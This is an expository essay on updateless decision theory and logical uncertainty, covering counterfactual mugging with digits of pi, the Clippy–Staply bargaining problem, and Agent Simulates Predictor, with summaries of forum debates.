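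1. An agent should always do what it would have precommitted to do.
2. Precommitting amounts to writing a successor program and collecting whatever the successor earns.
3. The writer doesn't have the resources to compute the digit, but the successor will.
4. The writer has only one thing to decide, which is whether the successor pays when Omega asks. That is a single bit of information.
5. Choosing "pay" is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
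6. A writer that thinks odd and even equally likely will accept the bet. Its successor will therefore pay, even after computing that the digit is even.

By the first premise, an agent that never had the chance to write a successor should pay as well.

Slepnev found this conclusion startling. To the successor, the request looks like a demand for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. If it pays, it does so for the sake of a world it knows is mathematically impossible. The agent would have to keep a logical prior, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that its own later calculations don't change. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* accepts this and holds that the digit game calls for a decision theory that is updateless about logic. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd could instead reject the idea that agents should bet on digits of pi as they bet on coins, but would then need another account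 of what the writer should do.

### Keeping a commitment one never made

Both sides agree that an agent that can bind itself before the game should do so. They disagree about whether an agent should pay if it first hears of the game when Omega asks for the money.

Critics of paying argue that this case differs from Newcomb's Problem, where a player who acts as if it had committed to leaving the $1,000 behind gets the million. An agent that refuses to pay Omega keeps its $100 and loses nothing, because it would have missed the $10,000 only if the coin or the digit had been different. The agent never actually committed to paying, so on this view defenders still have to explain why a commitment it would have made should bind it now.

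Defenders reply that people who think about how to make decisions are choosing how they will decide in future. Judged in advance, a method that pays Omega earns $4,950 more per game than one that refuses. An agent that decides to refuse when the moment comes is using a method it would have rejected beforehand. This is a good reason to adopt the paying method for future games, but less clearly a reason to pay in a game already under way, and critics can accept the first claim without accepting the second. A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's post made a similar distinction, saying that logical priors are very likely the right answer for deciding what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking which decision theory he himself should follow, which seemed much harder.

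Small sums may also make paying look easier to justify than it is. One critic replaces the $100 with the agent's hand and the $10,000 with saving the agent's life. Anyone who pays because the policy looked good in advance should also be willing to give up the hand, if the odds and benefits are good enough.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* tried to make paying intuitive with an everyday example. Your neighbour Bob learns that only two tickets remain in a lottery, and that one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so he buys one on your behalf for $100. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Most people would probably repay him, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But another commenter pointed out that you will go on living next to Bob, so repaying him is an investment in that relationship. A game with Omega has no later rounds, so the intuition may not apply.

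The first premise also depends on which games the agent thinks it might have faced. Another commenter on the same post invented No-mega, a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and otherwise play Omega's coin game. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − q) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000q dollars, so paying is better only if q is below about one third. An updateless agent can't ignore No-mega even after meeting Omega, because it weighs its policy by how things looked before the meeting, when both were possible. What it "would have precommitted to" therefore depends on its prior, even when the game involves no mathematics.

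Some people would pay when the payment depends on a coin flip but refuse when it depends on a digit of pi. One participant in the 2012 discussion explained the difference by noting that an updateless agent judges its policy across a fixed collection of possible worlds. When the agent sees the coin, it learns which of these worlds it is in, but the collection doesn't change. If it calculates the digit instead, it learns that some of the worlds were never possible, so the policy that looked best at the start may no longer look best. The participant thought that the agent probably shouldn't pay, and that the updateless theory hadn't been designed for such cases.

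In reply to the idea that logical facts are special, another participant imagined an ordinary physical fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Before anyone solves the problem, ignorance of the combination and ignorance of the contents seem to be the same. This is a good reason for the writer to treat digits and coins alike when placing bets, but it doesn't settle whether the successor should do so after learning the answer.

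### Facts as plain as 1 = 1

Suppose Omega says, "1 = 1, so I am asking you for $100. If 1 had not equalled 1, I would have given you $10,000, provided that you would pay now." A causal agent would never have committed to pay, because it would have known in advance that 1 = 1, so p would have been 1 and committing would have meant a certain loss of $100. If an updateless agent would never have made this commitment either, Slepnev's first premise gives it no reason to pay. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raised this objection and suggested that a logical coin may have to be harder to prove than simple statements about the agent.

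It wouldn't help a defender of paying to have the agent consult an even earlier state, in which it hadn't yet proved anything. Any agent that can do the sums in the table above already knows that 1 = 1. In the earlier state, the agent couldn't work out that half of $10,000 is more than half of $100, so it couldn't tell whether the commitment was a good one.

An agent that paid over plain facts could also be swindled indefinitely. Omega could collect $100 because 1 = 1, another $100 because 2 = 2, and so on. If Omega instead played the game with a long series of digits of pi that it hadn't selected for their parity, about half would be odd, and an agent that always paid would gain an average of $4,950 per game. The agent's uncertainty about a digit corresponds to how often such digits are odd, but no such frequency corresponds to a chance that 1 is not equal to 1.

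The objection limits Slepnev's conclusion but doesn't overturn the rest of his argument. He wrote that the agent should keep paying even when the digit looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. This can still be true if the digit is obvious to the successor but wasn't obvious to the agent that wrote it. As one commenter replied, an agent may want to bargain over complicated facts that its future versions will find trivial.

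Oddly, this means that two successors can act differently even when they know the same things about the digit and want the same money. Suppose they run on identical hardware and have both just proved that the 10,000th digit of pi is even. The first successor's writer had memorised the first 10,000 digits, while the second's knew only a dozen. The first successor refuses to pay Omega, and the second pays. Anyone who thinks that a rational choice depends only on an agent's present beliefs and goals will count this against the argument. Slepnev's defenders find it no odder than paying Omega after seeing how a coin landed.

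There is no sharp boundary between facts that are hard to work out and facts that are obvious. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the 10,000th digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, the smallest non-negative integer, or simply 0. The line could be drawn using the writer's credence, since a writer that can see at once that 10,000 is even won't commit, but it would then fall in different places for different writers. One defender of paying thinks it sensible to refuse over the first digit of pi, and that an agent could either pay or refuse over the fifth without being wrong. On this view, an agent may refuse a finite number of times while learning to reason, but refusing forever is a mistake.

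How Omega picks the fact matters too. Omega's motives don't affect how a coin lands, but Omega might know the digits of pi and deliberately choose an even one to extract $100. Nesov's thought experiment excludes this by assuming that Omega would run the game whatever the digit. A participant in the 2012 discussion said he would pay even over something as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4 if he could verify that Omega had made an honest attempt at randomness.

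The randomness can come from which fact is chosen. Suppose Omega draws a number from 1 to 100 and asks for $100 if it is even. If it draws 42, the statement "42 is even" is about as obvious as 1 = 1, but before the draw the agent gave a probability of one half to having to pay, so committing was worth $4,950. The agent was unsure which number would be drawn, not whether 42 is even. The value of committing depends on the agent's credence, when it commits, that it will have to pay. That credence can be below 1 because the agent doesn't know the result of a draw or because it hasn't had time to compute the answer. Neither applies in the 1 = 1 game, so the agent is certain it will have to pay.

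Others think an agent should treat observations and calculations differently. Their agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, but always acts on the results of its calculations. It therefore pays when the game depends on a coin flip, but refuses when it depends on a digit of pi. Supporters like this design because the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. They admit that it would do badly if games like Omega's digit game were common, but they see no reason to expect that, and an agent that foresaw such a game could still write a successor that pays.

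### What Omega works out about an impossible case

To make its forecast when the digit is odd, Omega must determine what the agent would have done if the digit had been even and the agent had checked it. But an agent that correctly checks an odd digit finds that it is odd. One commenter on Slepnev's post concluded that the game isn't well defined. Someone conceded in reply that each world looks equally impossible from the other, so Omega faces the same difficulty as the agent, and stating the problem may be as hard as solving it.

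Nesov had anticipated the difficulty in 2009. He considered the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Adapted to the version in which Omega asks for money when the digit is even, an agent might contain the line

```
if is_odd(pi_digit(10001)): pay()
```

If Omega simply runs this program, it pays, because the digit is odd. Nesov's Omega instead performs surgery on the program. It replaces the calculation with the result that the calculation would have in the even case:

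```
if False: pay()
```

The altered program doesn't pay, so Omega withholds the $10,000. Omega has produced a different program, which can be run like any other. This doesn't change the digit of pi or introduce a contradiction into the code.

Which program is best depends on how Omega forecasts. The table compares two versions of Omega, for a writer that gives each parity a probability of one half. One version tells the program that the digit is even and runs it unaltered, and the other performs the surgery.

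| The successor's rule when Omega asks | Omega runs the program unaltered | Omega performs surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if its own calculation shows that the digit is odd | $5,000 | $0 |

The program that checks the digit never loses $100, because Omega only asks for real money when the digit is even, and the program then refuses to pay. If Omega runs it unaltered when the digit is odd, it detects that Omega's statement is false, pays in the simulation and earns the real $10,000. Nesov's post began as a reply to someone who recommended this program because it wins either way.

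This is a serious problem for Slepnev's claim that the writer has only one bit to choose. A writer that can't compute the digit can still tell the successor to compute it and act on the result. If Omega runs programs unaltered, this instruction is better than always paying, and the successor never has to act for the sake of an impossible world. Slepnev's argument works only if Omega alters the successor's calculation when making its forecast, or if the successor can't do the calculation while Omega is simulating it.

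Surgery is also difficult because the calculation may be scattered through obscure machine code rather than written as a single expression. Omega would then have to find every part that depends on the digit. Nesov thought the meaning of the question would identify the right parts. That is plausible for a remote digit of pi, which few other calculations use, but much less plausible for the parity of 1, which affects almost everything the program does.

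A commenter illustrated the difficulty by asking what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies one decimal digit at a time would get 38. A computer that multiplies in binary never uses 3 × 3 = 9 as a step, so it would still get 39. Two programs that give the same answer to every real multiplication can therefore give different answers after surgery.

According to another reply to Nesov, there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the 10,001st digit were even. Omega's answer is more or less arbitrary and depends on Omega's source code. An agent that knew this code, and expected a large enough prize, would rewrite itself to make Omega compute the profitable answer. On this argument, no way of deciding is reflectively consistent if games of this kind count, because for any way of deciding there could be an Omega that makes the agent want to change it. Dai wrote in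 2012 that he had raised the same issue before.

The reply also described a version with an objective answer, in which Omega finds out what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even by running the agent's code on that message. This game is as well defined as the one with the coin. But this is the Omega in the middle column of the table, so an agent with time to check the message can win without paying. An agent without that time is in the same position as one that can't see the coin, and should commit to pay.

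Dai proposed another way to understand surgery. If Omega edits the agent's program and runs the edited copy, the agent can't be certain that it is running the original code. When its calculation shows an even digit, either the digit is even, or it is odd and Omega edited the program to show an even one. The agent should therefore act as if it didn't know the digit, and pay. It only has to believe that it might be an edited copy whose payment earns the original $10,000, not that a mathematical truth could have been otherwise. This explanation works only if Omega makes its forecast by running such a copy, rather than by reasoning about the agent's code.

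### Preferring the shorter proof

If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both theorems, because their shared condition is false. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that an Omega that reasons about code should believe whichever has the shorter proof. The commenter noted that agents that search for proofs about their own actions already use a similar rule.

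Suppose the digit is odd and the shortest proof of this takes a billion characters. If the successor always pays when Omega asks, a few hundred characters are enough to prove from its text that it pays if the digit is even. Proving that it refuses if the digit is even requires first proving that the digit is odd, which takes a billion characters. Omega therefore forecasts that the successor pays, and hands over the $10,000.

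If the successor pays only when its own calculation shows an odd digit, the short proof has the opposite conclusion. Given that its method is correct, an even digit would make the calculation show "even", and the successor would refuse. The rule therefore gives the same forecasts as surgery for all three programs in the table, without Omega having to locate the calculation inside the code.

The rule fails when the digit has a short proof. Suppose somebody finds a 50-character proof that the digit is odd. Both statements about the successor then have proofs of little more than 50 characters, which don't depend on what the successor does. No successor can make the truth about itself provable in fewer characters, so the forecast depends on small, arbitrary details of notation. Another commenter asked why the agent should be penalised for this, and the 1 = 1 objection was a reply to that question.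 If the fact is easier to prove than anything about the agent, perhaps the agent shouldn't have wanted to pay.

But this answer treats two different conditions as one. The agent wants to commit if its credence that the digit is even is below the threshold. Omega rewards the commitment if the digit's parity is harder to prove than the agent's behaviour. A writer that hasn't noticed the 50-character proof may still give each parity a probability of one half and commit, expecting $4,950, even though Omega's forecast has become arbitrary. Both conditions fail together in the 1 = 1 game, so that example can't show which of them matters. The writer's decision depends on its credence, while proof length is a separate part of the description of this particular Omega.

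The rule also favours agents that are easy to analyse. If a successor deliberates so elaborately that proving it pays takes ten billion characters, Omega can refute the condition with a shorter proof. A simple program with exactly the same behaviour would get the $10,000. Proof lengths also depend on the choice of axioms. As one participant pointed out, a theorem added as an axiom can be used without being proved, so different agents would disagree about which connections are natural. An Omega that has stored the digits of pi as axioms can refute the condition in a line. The forecast therefore still depends on how somebody built Omega, although the rule was meant to make it less arbitrary.

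The mathematician Scott Garrabrant avoids the problem by replacing Omega with an ordinary opponent in a card game. Alice receives a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If Alice shows her low cards, she loses nothing when she has one, but Bob infers that any hidden card is high and she loses $1 each time, for an average loss of $0.50 per game. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses $0.25 every game.

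When Alice holds a low card, she is in the same position as the agent facing Omega. Showing it would save her $0.25 now, but a policy of showing low cards would cost her more overall. The game becomes a case of logical uncertainty if a computer deals the card using a formula that neither player has time to work out. Whichever card Alice then gets, getting the other was mathematically impossible, but nobody has to reason about an impossible world to see which policy is best. The remaining weakness is that in a single game, Alice has a reason to hide a low card only if Bob is good at predicting her policy.

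### When Omega asks either way

Chris Leong and Slepnev independently proposed a symmetric version, the counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, announces the result and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it forecasts that the agent would have paid after the opposite result. Suppose the coin lands heads. The agent's total winnings are as follows:

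| | Would have paid on tails | Would have refused on tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays on heads** | $9,900 | −$100 |
| **Refuses on heads** | $10,000 | $0 |

Refusing is worth $100 more in each column, so it dominates paying, just as defection dominates cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent's response to the other coin result acts as the second player. A causal agent refuses on both heads and tails and gets nothing. An updateless agent pays on both and gets $9,900 either way. An evidential agent can also get $9,900 if it believes its two responses are closely enough correlated.

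Leong extended the game to digits of pi. Omega announces the parity of the digit, asks for $100, and forecasts what the agent would do if told the opposite. Because Omega only has to run the agent on a different input, the forecast is well defined even when that input describes an impossible world. As before, an agent that always pays earns $9,900 for certain.

An agent that can compute the digit can do slightly better by refusing if the announcement agrees with its own calculation and paying if it doesn't. The announcement is true in the real game, so the agent keeps its $100. Because the announcement is false in Omega's forecast, the simulated agent pays and the real one receives $10,000. The argument for always paying in the digit version therefore holds only if the agent can't check the announcement or Omega interferes with the check.

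Leong hoped the symmetric game would also show that the agent should pay in counterfactual mugging, because the game seems to prove that an agent shouldn't consider only the branch it is in. Supporters add that they know of no case in which an agent that ignores the other branch does better however the coin lands. But one critic pointed out that paying in the symmetric game benefits the agent in its own world. An agent that expects to respond the same way to heads and tails can pay for the sake of the $10,000 it is about to receive, just as a player in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate for the sake of its own payoff.

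A defender of the symmetric game accepted this criticism and suggested that Omega ask for $200 on tails, so that a consistent agent couldn't assume it would respond the same way to both results. Whether or not this breaks the link between the two responses, the agent still receives any money in its own world. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays gets nothing back, and it would have received the $10,000 only in a world that the coin or the digit has already ruled out.

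## An exchange between two agents with different goals

In counterfactual mugging, Omega sets the terms and has nothing to gain. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) adds a second player with a goal of its own. One agent is a paperclip maximizer, which wants only that there be as many paperclips as possible. The other is a staples maximizer. Commenters on the post call them Clippy and Staply. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi and creates a universe that depends on the result:

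| Millionth digit of pi | Agent in control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Clippy | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staply | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |

Either way, Omega gives control to the agent that can do less with it. The digit is odd, so Clippy wakes up in control, and its own calculation confirms what Omega says. Staply then asks Clippy to hand over the universe. Staply argues that, before learning the digit, Clippy would have wanted a deal in which whichever agent got control gave it to the other, because a one-half chance of 10^20 paperclips is better than a one-half chance of 10^10. Dai asks whether Clippy should now keep to this deal even though the agents never made it.

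### The game before anyone knows the digit

Suppose both agents hear the rules while they still give each parity a probability of one half. Each decides whether to hand over the universe if it gets control. The table gives the expected numbers of paperclips and staples, in that order.

| | Staply would hand over | Staply would keep control |
|---|---|---|
| **Clippy would hand over** | 5×10^19, 5×10^19 | 0, 5×10^19 + 5×10^9 |
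| **Clippy would keep control** | 5×10^19 + 5×10^9, 0 | 5×10^9, 5×10^9 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Keeping control adds 5×10^9 to an agent's expected total whatever the other would do, but both do far better if both would hand it over. An agent gains ten billion times as much from the other's cooperation as from its own defection, compared with twice as much in the standard game.

With stakes like these, even a very weak link between the agents' choices justifies cooperation. In the standard game, the probability that the other player's move matches one's own had to be above three quarters. Here it only has to exceed one half by more than 5×10^−11. One commenter on Dai's post would hand over control only if sure that Staply would do the same with the roles reversed, but before the digit is known, cooperation requires much less certainty than that. Some link is still necessary. A causal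 agent takes Staply's choice as given, so it would not bind itself alone, though it would sign a contract that bound them both.

The exchange stops being worthwhile when one agent is nearly certain of the digit. Let p be the credence that the digit is odd. For Clippy, the exchange is worth 10^20(1 − p) paperclips and keeping control is worth 10^10 p, so it prefers the exchange when

$$p<\frac{1}{1+10^{-10}}\approx 1-10^{-10}.$$

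By the same calculation, Staply prefers the exchange when p is above about 10^−10. Suppose Clippy consults a calculator that is wrong once in a billion times, and it shows "odd". Clippy should still want the exchange, because it expects 10^11 paperclips with it and slightly under 10^10 without it.

Doubts of this kind no longer give Clippy a reason to give up the universe once Omega has put it in control. Even if the calculator and Omega were both wrong about pi, Clippy would still have the universe, and giving it away would produce no paperclips. The relevant credence is therefore the agent's credence that it will be the one in control. One participant called checking the parity "a ritual of cognition without purpose", because Clippy already knows it from Omega's announcement.

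### What the agents lose by learning the digit

After both agents learn that the digit is odd, Clippy can keep control of the universe and get 10^10 paperclips, or hand it over and get none. Staply has nothing to offer in return, because its promise to hand over control was valuable only while the digit might have been even. Clippy therefore keeps control. If the digit had been even, Staply would have kept control for the same reason.

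Each agent can foresee this. If they bind themselves before learning the digit, each expects 5×10^19 of what it wants. If they learn it first, each expects 5×10^9. Vladimir Nesov, who argued with Dai in the comments, found it odd that learning the digit seems to be bad news either way. Clippy expects 5×10^19 paperclips from the deal before the calculation, but afterwards it expects only 10^10 if the digit is odd and none if it is even. Good and bad news must balance out on average when the prospect is fixed, but here the news also changes what the agents will do.

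An agent deciding alone can't expect to lose by receiving free information, since it can ignore the information. In a game, it matters who else knows that the agent has it. If Clippy secretly learns the digit before signing a contract with Staply, it can sign when the digit is even and refuse when it is odd, which is slightly better for Clippy than an honest exchange. But if Staply knows that Clippy has done the calculation, it will take Clippy's willingness to sign as evidence that the digit is even. Staply would then be giving up control for nothing, so it refuses. Clippy would have done better if it could have shown that it had no calculator.

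### Shared knowledge and past ignorance

Nesov first defended an agent that keeps control. He thought it was a mistake to base cooperation on what the agents would have promised in the past. An agent may not have existed early enough to make the promise, and it would have had to plan for every situation it might later face. Updateless agents can instead coordinate now, even if their circumstances are mutually exclusive. Each sets aside whatever it knows that the others don't, works out the best joint policy from what remains, and then applies that policy to its own situation.

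If Omega had tossed a coin, this method would lead to the exchange. The Clippy that gets control on heads and the Staply that gets control on tails have seen different results, so they ignore the result and judge the policy across both cases. Nesov argued that a digit of pi is different because any agent with enough computing power can work it out. Both agents know that the digit is odd and can use that knowledge when choosing a policy. They then give the even case no weight, and Clippy should "take the whole pie".

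On this view, it doesn't matter that the digit was once hard to prove, as long as both agents have proved it by the time they coordinate. But it is doubtful that they share this knowledge. Clippy would benefit from the cooperation of the Staply that would have been in control if the digit had been even, and that Staply would have checked the digit and found it even. Nesov's argument assumes that this Staply calculates correctly and so also finds an odd digit, which means it knows its own situation is impossible.

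Dai replied by giving Clippy an earlier choice. Suppose Omega explains the rules before revealing the digit, and offers to replace Clippy with a program that will hand over control. Clippy can't compute the digit yet but will be able to later. Accepting seems worth 5×10^19 paperclips and refusing only 5×10^9. Dai asked under what decision theory Clippy would refuse. An agent that accepts the replacement, but would have kept control if left alone, is not reflectively consistent.

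Nesov first questioned whether the replacement would achieve anything, since an agent that can make a decision later usually loses nothing by waiting. The exceptions he allowed were that the agent might have less computing power later, or might need to prove its commitment to a player that couldn't follow its later reasoning. Dai ruled out a shortage of computing power. The need to prove commitment is more relevant, because the figure of 5×10^19 depends on Staply replacing itself too. If Clippy replaces itself in secret, and Staply's choice has no connection with Clippy's, Clippy loses 5×10^9 paperclips on average and gains nothing.

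Dai's reply nevertheless persuaded Nesov that he didn't know the right answer. Nesov now thought there should be some way to make the 10^20 paperclips accessible, and suggested that the game had four players: the actual Clippy and Staply, and their counterparts in the case where the digit is even. The counterparts know that they are impossible but can still reason. He compared them to Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. That axiom is false, but one can still derive theorems from the system in an orderly way. If all four players set aside the digit and their own roles, they will choose the exchange.

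Nesov then changed his mind again. He argued that only the agent without control can receive the 10^20 and only the agent in control can give it, so an agent that knows it is in control has no reason to provide the prize. Learning the digit makes one agent stronger and the other weaker, so it is not paradoxical that the weaker agent gets less. He withdrew this argument too, in an edit to the same comment.

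As he moved between these positions, Nesov did not dispute any of the payoffs, but he was unsure whether the pair in the impossible case should count as parties to the decision. If they do, learning the digit destroys almost all the value the players could have had. If they don't, the 10^20 paperclips were never available, and only ignorance made them seem so. Another commenter asked how an agent that values only paperclips could conclude that Staply should be in charge, when handing over control in the actual universe means there will be no paperclips.

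One proposal is to treat an agent's prior as a measure of how much it cares about each possible world, including worlds where the digit is even. A Clippy that cares about both cases equally would hand over control, and a Clippy that gives the impossible case no weight would keep it. Either choice is then consistent, but the proposal gives no reason to prefer one. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that mathematical statements only describe things, so an agent should care about what they describe and not about the statements.

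The bargaining problem is easier to state than counterfactual mugging with a digit, where the payoffs depend on Omega's forecast for an impossible case. Slepnev suggested that Clippy faces a similar difficulty, because it can't tell whether Staply's offer is fair without knowing how Staply would have assessed Clippy if the digit had been even. Dai answered that this assessment is part of the solution rather than the problem. One can write down every payoff without it, but may still be unable to say what the agents should do.

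### Cooperating across many games

Considering the impossible case may be unnecessary if the agents play the game often enough elsewhere. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that a vast number of parallel universes presumably contain games of this kind, with the roles reversed in about half of them. If agents like Clippy and Staply always hand over control, Staplies in some of those universes will produce 10^20 paperclips each. Over a million games, that is about 5×10^25 paperclips, compared with about 5×10^15 if everyone keeps control.

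These paperclips would really exist, and none of the agents has to be ignorant of anything. The commenter observed that the argument doesn't need pi either. Omega could fly to a planet, find two agents with unrelated goals, and offer one of them a choice between 10^10 units of its own utility and 10^20 of the other's, though the commenter wasn't sure what common scale these units would be on. Another reader, commenting on Dai's post, reached a similar conclusion without parallel universes. If Staply decides in the same way as Clippy, Staply shouldn't even need to make the offer. Clippy should hand over the universe as soon as it learns, from Omega or from its own research in cosmology, that the universe is better suited to staples. The reader found this strongly counterintuitive.

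Exact repetitions of Dai's game would not help the argument, because the millionth digit of pi is odd in every universe and Clippy would be in control each time. If the game used a coin toss instead, repetitions would have different results. The argument therefore requires games that use other digits or assign the roles differently. As in counterfactual mugging, it also matters how Omega chose the digit.

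The agents' goals must also allow both of them to gain from trade. If one agent wants as many paperclips as possible minus the number of staples, and the other wants the reverse, any gain for one is a loss for the other, and wins in different universes cancel out. The goals must be unrelated to the fact in question, too. The commenter who proposed the argument wondered what would happen if Clippy wanted pieces of paper saying that the millionth digit of pi is odd.

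*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formalizes this kind of cooperation. The agents have different values and live in parts of a large universe that can't affect each other. An agent that cooperates gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere do so too, and all of them can gain from the resulting trade. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem in which the agents are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. The agents also need to arrive at the same compromise. This is simple in Dai's game, which has one obvious exchange, but harder when many agents want many different things.

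Nesov objected that appealing to other games breaks the rules of the thought experiment. Nesov argued that an agent that takes the whole pie does well at getting each particular pie, and that dividing all possible pies is a different problem, in which an agent can reasonably act differently. Another participant replied that thought experiments can't be isolated from other games like this, and that it is fair to ask which decision theory does well at problems of this type, given that about half of all logical coins land heads. Nesov accepted that Clippy should cooperate to the extent that nobody can isolate its game from the others, but thought the problem should then be restated to include them. The other participant agreed.

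The argument from many games therefore addresses a different problem from Dai's. Its reason for Clippy to cooperate would be just as good if everybody had always known every digit of pi, and it doesn't apply to a game that is the only one of its kind. In practice, though, Clippy could rarely be sure that its game was the only one. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a single reversed game exists, with a Staply that will do whatever Clippy does. By handing over control, Clippy would then give up 10^10 paperclips and gain an expected 10^11.

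*Geometric UDT*, a recent proposal for revising updateless decision theory, suggests when an agent should accept a loss in one case to gain in another. It divides the agent's prior into hypotheses and treats them like parties in a negotiation. If they reach no agreement, the agent follows the policy that updates on what it learns. Otherwise it follows the Nash bargaining solution, the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback.

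Suppose "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" are separate hypotheses in Dai's game. Under the odd hypothesis, handing over control loses 10^10 paperclips and gains nothing, so there is no agreement and Clippy keeps control. If a single hypothesis covers both parities, handing over control is a gain on average, so Clippy does it. A hypothesis that there are many games with different digits would also favour cooperation. The result depends on how one divides the prior, so the proposal moves the dispute about impossible cases to that earlier choice.

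### Negotiating over a joint project

Dai applies the idea to two people who are building an AI system together and must agree on its goals. They don't yet know how powerful it will be, or how efficiently it will serve each person's aims. Some of this uncertainty is logical, since the answers may follow from facts they already have. They could agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions, but the weights may look wrong once they know what the system can do. Or they could give the system both utility functions and have it choose the weights later, using a formal bargaining rule.

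In the paperclip game, waiting to learn the digit can halve what each person expects to get, although it ensures that neither ends up with nothing. Suppose one person wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and they agree in advance that one paperclip counts as much as one staple. Their system will then make 10^20 of whichever product the universe suits, so each person expects 5×10^19. If the system instead waits until it knows the digit and then applies the Nash bargaining solution, with nothing for either person if they fail to agree, it will devote half its resources to each product. One person will get 5×10^19 and the other 5×10^9, so before the digit is known, each expects about 2.5×10^19.

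Fixed weights have a different weakness when the two people disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that fixed weights are then not generally Pareto optimal, which means that another arrangement could be better for one person without being worse for the other, each judging by their own beliefs. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of resources. One is 90 per cent sure that a digit is odd, and the other is 90 per cent sure that it is even. An equal split gives each of them 50. If the system gives everything to whoever turns out to be right, each expects 90. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) works out how a Pareto-optimal system should shift its priorities towards the person whose beliefs better predicted its observations, and compares this to settling a bet. The loser will no longer like the arrangement, so it must be binding before the facts come out.

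One commenter gave the more familiar example of a single person with conflicting values. Dai's problem suggests keeping those values separate until more logical facts are known, rather than merging them into one weighted average as the person might expect to do. Another commenter considered this the safe default because it avoids discarding information that might matter later. It has the same drawback as before if bargaining between the values happens only after those facts are known.

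Dai also asks whether the two builders should follow Staply's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes a similar argument about total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. A total utilitarian should once have agreed to give up influence in a universe with limited resources in return for influence in much larger ones. If this universe turns out to be small, it might be rational to act as though the deal had been made, though the post adds that a total utilitarian may not accept this.

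To bargain from pretended ignorance, the parties must agree on which facts to ignore. Dai asks what deal Clippy would have made if it hadn't known the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2, and the 1 = 1 version of counterfactual mugging raises the same problem. Two builders can at least start from what they knew when they began to negotiate. If they go back further, the builder disadvantaged by the known facts will want to ignore them, and the other will not.

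## A player that can compute what the other will do

Clippy and Staply both expected to lose by learning a digit of pi, because each would have acted on it. A player can also lose by learning what its opponent will do. If it has far more computing power than the opponent, it can run the opponent's program to find out its move in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, this lets the stronger player win every time. In games that reward cooperation, it can deprive the stronger player of most of the payoff it could have had.

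### Agent Simulates Predictor

The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's Problem in which the agent is the stronger party. As usual, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the visible $1,000 behind. This predictor can't run the agent's program. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much it can compute. The agent follows updateless decision theory and has time to run the predictor's whole program. Decision theorists call this problem Agent Simulates Predictor. It goes as follows:

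1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast, which now has probability 1.
2. That probability stays at 1 whichever act the agent supposes it takes. The agent therefore treats the contents of the opaque box as the same for both acts.
3. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent takes both.
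4. The predictor knows the agent's theory and knows that it has time for the simulation. It can follow steps 1 to 3 without running anything, because they lead to the same act whatever the simulation shows. It leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent's simulation correctly shows a forecast of two boxes, and the agent gets $1,000.

An updateless agent with a slower computer could do much better. If it had no time to run the predictor, it would still regard the forecast as depending on its own choice, so it would take only the opaque box. A predictor that understood this would have filled that box.

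Running the simulation is much like looking into transparent boxes. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 when the boxes are transparent, because it chose its policy before it looked. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't protect it from what it learns by simulation, since the usual form of updateless decision theory sets aside observations but not the results of calculations. To set aside both, an agent would need a logical prior, as in the digit version of counterfactual mugging.

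### When each side searches for proofs

A proof-searching updateless agent can fall into the same trap, depending on which side has the stronger axioms. Suppose the agent searches as in the twin game, starting with the best payoff, here $1,001,000, and working down. One side searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, with a halting oracle if necessary. The other searches only proofs up to a large fixed length, but in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger, and it proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true.

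Suppose first that the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a limit, while the predictor searches in Peano arithmetic without one. The agent's run is finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove what the agent does by writing out the run, and the predictor will find that proof. ZFC can prove this in a short argument, and can also prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about the agent's act is true. The agent can therefore prove that the prediction will match its act, so that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. It finds no proof that an act yields $1,001,000, because if it did, it would take that act and get less, making the proof's conclusion false. It therefore takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

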